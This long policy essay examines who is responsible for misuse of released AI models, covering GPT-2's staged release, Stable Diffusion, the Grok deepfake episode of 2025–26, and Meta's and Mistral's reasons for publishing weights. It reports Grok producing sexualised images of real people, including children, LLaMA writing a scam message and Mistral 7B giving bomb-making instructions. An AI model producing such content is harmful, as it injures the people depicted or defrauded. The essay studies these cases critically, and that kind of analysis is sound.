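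The Cornell team also asked readers to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI gave the small last increase as a reason for publishing the full model in November. But this compared the full model with a version OpenAI had itself published three months earlier. The full model scored 0.84 higher than the 355-million version, which was the one available in May. A developer that compares each release only with its own previous one could reach a dangerous model by steps that each look harmless.

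A terrorism and extremism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2, but not that any had done so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine posts. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts but also 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written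 posts and 990 human ones.

The need to detect generated text also gave OpenAI a reason to publish the model. Larger models write text that is harder to detect, but a detector trained on that text becomes more reliable, so defenders benefit from having the model. However, forgers who have the detector can check their work against it.

OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no case of either. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Anyone who had downloaded a version could use it privately, so the search would have missed a careful propagandist.

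### What the replications changed

Jeremy Howard, a founder of fast.ai, was undecided about the release. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, he estimated that training such a model would cost another organisation about $100,000, including trial and error, and take at least a couple of months. He welcomed the extra time, but he thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government, which could easily pay, and that withholding the model would mainly keep it from small organisations that might help to build defences.

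Connor Leahy, an undergraduate, trained a model as large as the full GPT-2 and at first meant to publish it. As he explained in *Addendum*, he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his model was much worse, with a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA compared with GPT-2's 8.6. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He still decided not to publish it, partly because someone could have used it as a shortcut to a better model.

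By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size model. That month two master's students at Brown University published one. Neither had a background in language modelling, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, and they wanted to show that partial publication was futile. By November other developers had released even larger models, and OpenAI carried out the last stage of its release mainly to complete the experiment.

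The replications showed that withholding GPT-2 would not keep it from a rich and determined government. They are weaker evidence against the more modest aim of gaining time. About six months passed between the announcement and the students' release, and several groups that could have ended the delay sooner chose not to. Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, withheld its larger model, as did the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Leahy's difficulties also suggest that a paper and a large computer were not quite enough to reproduce GPT-2. Such a delay depends on restraint and security, and it can be much shorter. Solaiman recounts that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release in 2022.

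### What the two sides disagreed about

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) sorted the dispute into four disagreements. People differed over how much openness is worth for its own sake, and over how the risk of misuse compares with the risks of secrecy, such as giving a few laboratories too much power. They also disagreed about whether holding back research achieves anything when others can repeat it, and about whether much more capable models were coming, in which case it made sense to practise early.

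The four questions don't include whether technology is neutral. Two people who both considered GPT-2 a mere tool could still have disagreed about all of them, and the last three are at least partly questions of fact.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also warned against the common assumption that a technology is safe because nobody has misused it yet. Before misuse becomes routine, people with bad intentions have to hear about the technology, turn it into something they can use, and find it profitable. If a technology has not been misused, the reason may be that one of these steps has not happened yet. Face2Face, a method for changing the expressions of a person on video, had existed for three years without anybody turning it into an easy-to-use product. But once a technology is easy to use and criminals have profited from it, it is hard to limit its availability again.

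In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined the claim that publication helps defenders. They noted that both sides of the GPT-2 debate had borrowed from computer security. OpenAI had called its policy "responsible disclosure", which in security means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied, as security researchers often do, that attackers will find the flaw anyway and that secrecy delays the fix.

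Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe trace this to particular features of software. Attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. The maker can usually write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches everyone through automatic updates. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. A paper on how to make a dangerous virus may help attackers immediately, while a vaccine may take years to develop or never be found.

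Fake text is more like the locks than the software, because no company can fix people's willingness to believe what they read, and the detectors were not good enough. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. They considered only the effects on security, so publishing could still be justified on other grounds, such as scientific progress.

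They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. A laboratory should ask which decision it would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, the laboratories are like Morrow's fishing crews, each correct that its own restraint changes little.

### Why so little harm came to light

Little harm from GPT-2 was recorded. This may be because it was a harmless tool, because it was too weak to be worth misusing, or because OpenAI's caution worked.

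The Middlebury experiment counts against the claim that GPT-2 was harmless, if "harmless" means that the model could not do the things OpenAI feared. If it means only that the model was neutral, the record is not evidence either way, because a neutral tool can be misused constantly or never, depending on who has it and what it saves them.

It is easier to assess whether the caution was needed, because OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and little recorded harm followed then either. If the delay had been holding back many propagandists, some of them should have started using the model once it was available. This evidence is not conclusive, since better models soon appeared and gave propagandists less reason to use GPT-2. The delay may also have helped by giving people time to prepare, but there is little sign of preparations strong enough to explain the lack of recorded harm.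 Detection, the most obvious one, never reached the accuracy that OpenAI thought necessary.

That leaves the model's weakness as the most likely explanation, and OpenAI's observations support it. The model needed a few tries to produce a good sample. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, so somebody had to read them all and discard the bad ones. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as output became more reliable. On Morrow's account, convincing fakes had become easier to make, but perhaps not easy enough for many more people to start making them. The evidence cannot rule out misuse that nobody noticed.

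OpenAI could not have known this in February 2019, and a short delay was reasonable on what it did know, because it could still publish the model later but could not take it back once published. The delay left researchers and small companies with only smaller versions for nine months. OpenAI handled the announcement badly, however, and would have had a better case if academics had received the model before journalists did. Lawfare gave it credit for later sharing the model with trusted partners, which reduced the advantage that secrecy gives to large institutions.

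### GPT-3 and hosted access

In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, as a hosted model through a programming interface. It kept the weights rather than releasing them in stages. Tech Policy Press' *In the name of openness* later described GPT-3 as closely guarded and contrasted it with OPT-175B, an open alternative from Facebook.

This changed what people could reasonably expect of OpenAI. GPT-2's licence had asked users to "use GPT-2 responsibly" and to label what they made with it. Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce this, and a member of OpenAI's policy team told him that such licences could not practically be enforced around the world, for example against authoritarian governments. GPT-3 was a hosted model, so OpenAI could turn down a customer or close an account.

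A company with these powers can still blame a fraudster for a fraud, but it can less easily claim that the fraud was beyond its control, particularly if it had warning signs and kept answering the fraudster's requests. Shevlane compared staged release, the GPT-3 interface and the ethics rules of AI conferences, and concluded that the interface gave the laboratory the most ownership of its technology's effects on society.

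The interface also gave OpenAI more power over potential critics, since outsiders could study GPT-3 only on the company's terms. OpenAI had similar power on a smaller scale in 2019, when it picked the partners who examined GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing their access.

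## Who is responsible for what image generators are used to make?

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3 or of DALL-E 2, the image generator it announced in April 2022. Four months later Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of a comparable model called Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture. In late 2025 people began using Grok, a hosted chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. Stability AI and xAI both said that users were responsible for what they made, although Stability AI had given up control of its model and xAI could still change Grok at any time.

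### The Stable Diffusion release

Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described the model's licence as focused on "the ethical and legal use of the model as your responsibility". Anyone who passed the model on had to include the licence, and anyone who built a service on the model had to show the licence to users. The company also supplied a filter, on by default, to remove images "that may not be desired by the model user", and said users could readily adjust it.

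Such a filter protects the user from an unpleasant surprise, but someone who wants a sexual image of a colleague can turn it off, so it does little to protect the colleague.

Stability AI compared its models to paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, its 2023 statement to the US Congress, and wrote that "the user ultimately determines the content and usage of any generated material". This is only partly true. Unlike a painter, who makes every stroke, someone who types a sentence into an image generator leaves most of the picture to the model, and Stable Diffusion could produce inappropriate images even from prompts that seemed harmless. The details it added depended on its training data, which Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* describes as a massive set of images and captions scraped from the internet.

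The contrast with DALL-E 2 suggests how much the developer's choices mattered. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew report in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that OpenAI removed offensive pictures from the training data, withheld the model's weights, filtered prompts and outputs, blocked the names of famous people and banned users who kept trying to make prohibited images. They found Reddit posts by people who had tried and failed to make pornography with DALL-E 2, often losing their accounts, and they knew of no clear success. People were soon making realistic pornography with Stable Diffusion, and Reddit closed several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography for breaking its rules on non-consensual intimate images.

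This evidence is anecdotal, and users who succeed with a hosted model may prefer not to say so. But the two models had similar abilities, so the difference in what people managed to make probably came from the filters and the form of release.

Casper and his co-authors also blame OpenAI, which had shown that such a model was possible and published many details of how it worked. This helped others build one without the precautions. The charge seems weaker than the one against Stability AI, because other developers can still add their own safeguards to a published method, but it follows from the same principle that developers are responsible for foreseeable consequences.

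Later in 2022 Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for version 2.0 of its model, and some users protested. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the purpose was to prevent child abuse, not to censor sexual images ("NSFW", or not safe for work) as such. He wrote that an open model could not contain both children and sexual content: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW."

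Mostaque's reasoning is sound, because a model that has learned from both kinds of picture may combine them, even if every picture in the training data was legal. It is also hard to reconcile with the paintbrush comparison. Stability AI could decide what its model was able to depict, which no brush maker can do, and it chose differently in August and later in the year. The change did not affect copies of the first version that people already had.

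### Mostaque's case for openness

Mostaque gave other reasons for the release in an interview with the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, whose article the Taipei Times printed. He was more worried about the public lacking access to AI than about the harm his model could do, and he did not want "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" to control such models.

This is an argument about power, and it does not depend on the model being neutral. It may be stronger if models carry their makers' values, because it then matters more that several groups can make them. Olson had some sympathy with it, but objected that giving a product away does not make it democratic, since democracy depends on oversight. Mostaque replied that he had relied on several thousand developers and supporters, who discussed on the chat service Discord when a release would be safe. That is more consultation than most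 companies attempt, though people who might appear in the pictures without using the model had no obvious place in the discussion.

He also thought that fake images would spread whatever he did, and that people would learn to distrust pictures. Hugh Zhang had made a similar argument about GPT-2. The argument works better for political fakes than for sexual ones. A fake photograph of a prime minister no longer deceives viewers who assume it is fake, but a fake sexual picture can humiliate the woman in it even when every viewer knows a machine made it.

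Casper and his co-authors partly agree with Mostaque about inevitability. They accept that generators of offensive images would probably have appeared eventually, but not so soon, and they think a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers time to catch up.

Mostaque expected 99% of users to have good intentions. If ten million people used the model, the other 1% would be 100,000 people, each of whom could make pictures of many victims. Whether a release does more good than harm depends on how much benefit or harm each user causes, as well as on the percentage of users with good intentions.

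### What developers of deepfake software told researchers

A deepfake is a picture, video or audio recording that software has altered or generated, often to show a real person doing something they never did. Much of this software comes from open-source projects, whose code anyone may copy and change. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed people developing one such tool. Most discussion of ethical AI had dealt with private companies, and the researchers suspected that remedies designed for companies would suit open-source communities poorly.

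The developers gave four main reasons for limiting their own responsibility. The software engineer Coraline Ada Ehmke lists them as the arguments from Freedom Zero, openness, the hammer and inevitability.

Freedom Zero is the free-software movement's name for the freedom to run a program for any purpose. People who hold this principle will hesitate to forbid even uses they find disgusting. The argument from openness is that developers who publish code can no longer control it. One interviewee, quoted by Stack Overflow (2022), could not stop people from using the software in objectionable ways and said that open source's "positive is also its negative". People who argue that technology is neutral use the hammer as an example. The argument from inevitability is that the technology was coming anyway, so one project's restraint would change nothing.

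Only the hammer argument depends on technology being neutral. Freedom Zero is a claim about users' rights, and someone could defend it even for software they considered harmful. The arguments from openness and inevitability claim that the developer lacks power, so their strength depends on whether that is true. A developer cannot recall code that others have copied, but did choose to publish it and can choose whether to make the next version easier to use.

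The developers also did more than these arguments require. They felt they could not prohibit pornographic uses under their permissive licence, but they refused technical help to people making non-consensual pornography and banned them from the project's forums. They knew those people could still run the program. Refusing help makes abuse slower and more tedious, which on Morrow's account should deter some people, though presumably not those who are good with computers.

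The study covers one project, so it cannot show how common these views are, and interviewees may give reasons that had little to do with their original decisions. Its more lasting contribution may be a distinction that Widder explained on a podcast, summarised in the Open Source Initiative's *Building creative restrictions to curb AI abuse*. Some harms come from how developers implement a system, as with HP's face-tracking camera, and openness helps with these because outsiders can inspect the code and find the fault. But openness weakens accountability for harms that come from how people use a working system, since reading a deepfake program's code does not stop a harasser from running it.

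Websites that distribute the software have some of the power that its developers say they lack. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, quickly disabled one set of deepfake models after users reported them, because the models broke its rules on acceptable use. GitHub treated the face-swapping project deepfakes_faceswap more leniently. This difference is defensible if the disabled models had mainly abusive uses and the face-swapping project has many kinds of use, but GitHub's staff still have to make that judgment.

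The same problem arises with altered versions of Stable Diffusion. Casper and his co-authors noted that people could train the model further on as few as three to five pictures of a particular person, so that it could depict that person in new scenes. When somebody shares such a version and somebody else uses it to make an abusive picture, at least four parties have contributed: the original developer, the person who made the version, the site that offered it and the user. Counting these versions would show that the open release made them possible, but not how many pictures each produced or how many of those were sexual.

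### Grok and the pen

As complaints about Grok grew in early January 2026, DogeDesigner, a user of Musk's social network X, wrote that blaming Grok for inappropriate images was like blaming a pen for writing something bad. Musk replied that anyone who made illegal content with Grok "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", in a post that Soap Central's *We’re not kidding* reproduces. X's safety account repeated the warning but, as *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* pointed out, did not apologize for how Grok worked. xAI sent Fortune (2026) an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

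Musk's warning doesn't rule out that the company is also at fault. The pen comparison places more of the responsibility on users, as did the companies' lawyers when the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated. The commissioner's findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), are the most detailed public account of the case. X and xAI told the commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and argued that the person who typed the request was the one collecting and using the victim's personal information.

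The commissioner disagreed. Users supplied the requests and photographs, but the companies had built the tool, ran it on their own systems and offered it as part of a business. They could not claim that limiting the harm was impossible when they had decided how to design and deploy the tool.

| Date | What xAI or X changed |
|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Users could ask the @Grok account on X to make pictures and, about a month later, to edit them |
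| July 2025 | A new model, Grok Imagine, kept faces closer to the original photograph |
| 23–24 December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures on X, including other people's |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocked sexualised images of identifiable people through @Grok, and limited image-making there to paying users |
| 14 January 2026 | xAI extended the block to the rest of Grok |

Unlike a pen maker, xAI runs its product as a service. When a user asked @Grok for an altered photograph in a public conversation, xAI's computers made the picture and the account posted it there. In this respect xAI resembles a knife maker who also does the cutting to order. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a 14 January post in which Musk said that, with the adult setting on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults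 but not of real ones. xAI was therefore setting rules for what Grok would produce, which a manufacturer cannot do with a pen.

xAI had considered misuse in advance. Its privacy assessment mentioned realistic images for sexual exploitation and blackmail, but treated the danger as one of a few bad actors whom the company could identify by their accounts and ban. It rated the risk of occasional sexualised deepfakes as low. What it missed, according to the commissioner, was that a large number of users might do this if the safeguards let them. xAI also saw no need to assess @Grok separately, because the account only combined two existing services, making pictures and posting them. For someone in the pictures, that combination was most of the harm.

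### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated the total at about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Press reports cited by the commissioner gave 1.8 million for roughly the same period. The commissioner did not endorse any total, but concluded that abusive images were present, which the companies had not denied.

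AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 pictures that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of them showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The category includes bikinis, so the 53% is not a measure of how many pictures were illegal or made without consent. About 2% of the sample showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Not all of these pictures were sexualised, but Fortune mentions 30 of young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

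The companies' own figures are less informative. X had removed 126 posts by March 2026 after reports from users in Canada, but that number includes only pictures that someone saw, recognised as abuse and reported. xAI could not give a figure for its separate app and website, where pictures are private unless the user shares a link.

These numbers have faults, but they can be tied to one company's product, and even to particular weeks. Nobody can produce similar numbers for Stable Diffusion, because private copies leave no central record. Estimates for deepfakes in general are not a substitute. Casper and his co-authors cite one that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, nearly all of them featuring women. That estimate doesn't show how many such videos there were, and people were already making them before Stable Diffusion existed.

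The dates in the Grok case help separate what the model could do from how the companies offered it. Users had been able to edit pictures through @Grok since about April 2025, but the flood of images came in the last days of December. The new button made editing more visible, and interest surged after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of himself in a bikini on 31 December. It is impossible to say how much each contributed, but the ability to edit photographs had existed for months and cannot by itself explain the timing.

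AI Forensics found that by 13–14 January, after the first restrictions, the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire had fallen from over half to nearly 10%. Some of the fall may have come from bad publicity, users losing interest or the new charge for making pictures. X told the commissioner that its measures had cut violations by about half, but did not give the baseline. Abuse continued, and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised pictures when users said that the subjects had not consented. The companies took more than ten days to introduce the block after noticing the problem, and nothing suggests that they had to invent a new technology first.

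### What regulators did

The Canadian commissioner found in June 2026 that both companies had broken privacy law. He recommended suspending Grok's image tool until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, and he explained in INsauga's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* that he had no power to make them. But the companies agreed to annual outside audits and regular checks for abuse. They had added more safeguards by then, but the commissioner considered the complaint unresolved because they had not shown that these worked.

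Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case in January against X, the platform where the pictures appeared. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

X had a similar duty under EU law to assess the risks of its services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a possible risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The European Commission has not finished its investigation. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in December 2026, but Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the existing one.

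American states have targeted different conduct by companies. Since August 2026 Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users make non-consensual sexualised images, with fines of $500,000 for the companies behind them. xAI sued the state on freedom of expression grounds (Rochefort, *xAI attaque en justice l'État*, 2026) but failed to block the law (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November for misleading the public about safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. A further allegation is that Grok's "spicy mode" was built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). X's safety team replied that users had deliberately got around the protections. The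 courts have not decided the Virginia or Oregon case.

xAI has meanwhile pursued a user. In July it sued a man who, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, had made sexualised images of adults and children with Grok.

### Why not blame Photoshop?

The best reply on behalf of developers is that people have forged photographs with Photoshop for decades, and hardly anyone blames its maker, Adobe. A skilled Photoshop user may produce a better fake than an image generator does. Almost every improvement to an image editor also makes forgery easier, so if making forgery easier were enough to make a developer responsible, almost anyone who improved an image editor would be to blame.

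The law already gives victims some remedies against people who make fake images of them. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, lists claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and infliction of emotional distress, which victims can bring against users and, in limited cases, developers. It adds that the US constitution generally protects nudity and sexual content involving adults. A rule broad enough to prevent every abusive image would also block much legitimate art.

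Casper and his co-authors answer that if Photoshop is a musket, Stable Diffusion is an assault rifle. Older methods required many pictures of the victim, a lot of time or skill, while a beginner can now try again every few seconds until a picture looks right. They are right about the difference in effort, but the comparison with weapons leaves out the benefits. The same ease lets people who cannot draw illustrate a story and photographers extend a background or remove an unwanted object. Casper and his co-authors saw no fundamental social benefit in general image generators beyond entertainment. That seems too harsh, although nobody has measured the benefits as carefully as AI Forensics measured Grok's output.

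The Canadian commissioner applied a fairer test than ease of use, asking whether the developer could have achieved the same ends at comparable cost and with comparable benefits, but with less harm. Adobe mostly could not have done so with Photoshop's traditional tools, because they run on the user's own computer and a brush that could not paint skin would be useless to honest photographers. xAI could have done so with Grok by blocking requests to undress identifiable people before adding the button. Users would still have had an image editor, which the commissioner accepted the companies had a legitimate interest in offering.

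Stable Diffusion is a harder case. A better filter would have achieved little, because users could remove it. Leaving sexual images out of the training data, as Stability AI later did, would have made abuse harder from the start, but it would also have made the model less useful to artists who work with the nude, and determined users could have retrained it. Keeping the weights private would have allowed much stronger safeguards, but would have sacrificed the independence from a few large companies that Mostaque wanted. He could reasonably have thought that independence worth some misuse, but Stability AI was then weighing harms against benefits on behalf of people who had never agreed to its licence.

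## What reasons have companies given for publishing language model weights?

Stability AI defended Stable Diffusion by comparing it to a paintbrush and warning against letting a few companies control AI. Companies that publish language models have mostly used the second kind of argument. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has cited research, security and business reasons. Mistral AI, a French developer founded in 2023, has come closest to calling its models neutral.

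A company's stated reasons may differ from its real ones, so it helps to compare its decisions. If it regards all its models as tools but publishes only some of them, it must have another reason for treating them differently.

### Galactica and the LLaMA leak

In November 2022 Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model it had trained on about 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other documents. Meta meant it to help scientists summarise research and draft articles. Users soon showed that it invented references and wrote confidently worded encyclopaedia entries about things that did not exist, and Meta withdrew the demo after three days. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it".

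LeCun blamed the users, though he did not say that Galactica was neutral. His complaint is fair when applied to people who tried to make the model write something absurd. But it doesn't address the reports from scientists that Galactica made up references when they used it as Meta intended, because that was a fault in the system.

Meta withdrew the demo despite LeCun's argument, but it left Galactica's weights available to researchers. Unlike the demo, which Meta could shut down at any time, released weights could never be fully taken back. The decision still made some sense, because casual readers were more likely to encounter false science through a website than through a file of weights. Research norms also explain it well, since Meta's laboratory often published models along with its papers and had done so six months earlier with a large language model called OPT.

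Meta was more careful with its next model, LLaMA. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and shared the code and training details, but gave the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. Meta said at the time that it had limited the licence to research partly to prevent misuse. It would have had no reason to screen applicants if it had believed that restricting harmful uses was enough. Somebody leaked the weights on 3 March, and Meta tried to have the copies taken down.

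In June two US senators, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how few safeguards it had put in place. They also pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a message from someone pretending to be the recipient's son and asking for money, whereas LLaMA wrote it. The senators were accusing Meta of carelessness with something dangerous. That criticism does not depend on LLaMA being bad in itself, so calling LLaMA a tool would not have answered them.

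Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. Meta said that outside developers and researchers would find and fix problems faster than one company could, and that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. It accepted some responsibility for what people might do with Llama 2, and had paid more attention to safety than it had with the first model. Testers had tried to get harmful answers from Llama 2, Meta had trained the chat version to refuse to give them, and the licence listed forbidden uses.

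Meta has not published its deliberations, so it is not clear why it moved from screening applicants to open publication in five months. One plausible guess is that the leak showed the company what it stood to gain. A Google engineer argued in an internal memo, which also leaked that May, that Meta was the clear winner because outsiders were now improving its model for free. The argument that technology is neutral cannot explain the change, because it applies equally to LLaMA in February and Llama 2 in July.

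### Zuckerberg's case for Llama 3.1

Zuckerberg gave his fullest early defence of openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay he published in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. He expected open AI models to overtake closed ones, as Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix sold by large companies. He said developers would get a model they could adapt, run privately and use cheaply.

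Mark Zuckerberg said openly that Meta would benefit from releasing its models. Apple's rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want Meta to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and it would not lose that income by giving a model away. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, calls this strategy commoditising one's complements. A complement is something people use with a product, as drivers use petrol with cars, and a carmaker benefits when petrol becomes cheap. Cheap AI helps Meta in a similar way if it leads people to make more posts for Facebook and Instagram.

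Zuckerberg argued that if a small group deliberately misused a published model, large institutions could keep it in check because they would have the same models and far more computing power. He also argued that the United States could not reliably keep even unpublished models from a hostile government, whose spies could steal weights that fit on a portable drive. He thought critics should assess a model's marginal risk by comparing the information it provided with what people could already find through a search engine.

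These are all claims about consequences, and they could turn out to be wrong. If a future model gave a small group an advantage that no amount of computing power could offset, Zuckerberg's reasoning would count against publishing it. He had acknowledged this in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that April. He said Meta would not publish a model if its abilities changed in kind and publication seemed irresponsible, an exception that is inconsistent with the use-not-tool argument.

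Business strategy is enough to explain the release of Llama 3.1, and Meta's research culture made it easier. Lambert names LeCun among the people who favour openness for the sake of scientific progress. It is hard to say whether Meta would have released the weights without the strategic benefit, because in 2024 its researchers and its business side both favoured release.

### Mistral's programming language

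Mistral published its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. The model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama all refused to give. At a conference soon afterwards, Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch described his company's models "as a tool — almost as a programming language". According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he added that "a programming language can be used to make malware and software", and said that responsibility for safety "lies with the application maker".

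The comparison is almost exactly the moral claim, and Mensch moved directly from it to a claim about responsibility. He placed the responsibility on application makers, the companies that build products on the model, such as a bank that offers its customers a chatbot, rather than on the person typing the request. Mensch said that leaving out moderation "was not a mistake", because he thought the best way to achieve safety was to start with a model that could answer anything and let application makers restrict it to suit their products.

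This division of labour works for the bank, which has customers, a reputation and a legal department, but not for someone who downloads Mistral 7B to a home computer to ask about bombs. Because that person is both the application maker and the user, nobody else is in a position to add the restrictions they want to avoid.

Another weakness of the comparison is that a programming language contains no malware, so the criminal has to write it, whereas Mistral 7B supplied the instructions itself. Mensch could fairly have replied that people can find such instructions elsewhere, but that argument is about marginal risk and would hold for a thoroughly harmful book as well as for a neutral tool.

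Mensch did accept that companies like his had one duty, which was to give developers the means to restrict a model. Röttger, a researcher interviewed by 404 Media, objected that Mistral had not mentioned safety when it announced the model, so it had either run no safety tests or withheld the results. He thought that if Mistral wanted to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so explicitly. This is a good objection even on Mensch's view, since application makers cannot take responsibility for a model's behaviour if nobody has told them about it.

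Mistral published its model weights for commercial reasons. It was a few months old and needed developers to notice it, and Mensch expected many European businesses to avoid relying on American suppliers. On its website, Mistral told companies that they could adapt open models to their own problems and control their costs.

These reasons do not explain the missing safeguards as well. Meta also had strong reasons to publish, yet it trained the chat version of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. The neutrality claim may have made a difference, because someone who thinks of a model as a programming language will see little point in teaching it to refuse. But skipping safety work also saves time for a small company in a hurry, and Mensch gave his explanation after people had criticised the release. We cannot tell from his public statements whether he held this view before the company decided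 to leave out the safeguards.

Mistral's later choices suggest that the principle had limits. In February 2024 it offered a more capable model, Mistral Large, only as a hosted service. The argument that a model is a neutral tool applied as much to Mistral Large as to Mistral 7B, but Mistral Large was more valuable to sell. By 2026 Mensch was arguing that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over the businesses that depend on them. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* described this as a pitch for Mistral's own products as well as an argument. The warning may be correct, and it does not depend on technology being neutral.

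### Meta's Muse models

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote a short letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, about AI that would surpass human ability and help each person pursue their own goals. He wanted to share its benefits as broadly as possible, but expected new safety problems and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had mentioned this exception to Patel the year before, and the letter made it part of Meta's public position.

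The following April, Meta released Muse Spark only as a hosted model. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, it was also the first Meta model without open weights. A "frontier" model is one close to the most capable systems of its time. Meta hoped to open later versions (The Next Web, 2026).

On 10 August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Meta made it by distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. On 15 October, it published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two expensive desktop computers. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's framework for severe risks.

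Muse Spark Open is less capable than Muse Wonder, which Meta had released earlier the same week. Meta apparently withheld Muse Wonder's weights and offered it only as a hosted model, since AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) counts Muse Spark Open as the second open-weight model in the Muse series, after Glimmer.

Zuckerberg justified the return to openness in the August essay on distributing superintelligence widely. He argued that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, because nobody else could then check the laboratories' power. He came closest to the policy claim when discussing biological weapons, where he expected governments to find physical materials easier to control than the spread of knowledge, but he still wanted laboratories to keep reducing the risks in their models. He also announced that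 Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them, which would serve little purpose if only users could be at fault.

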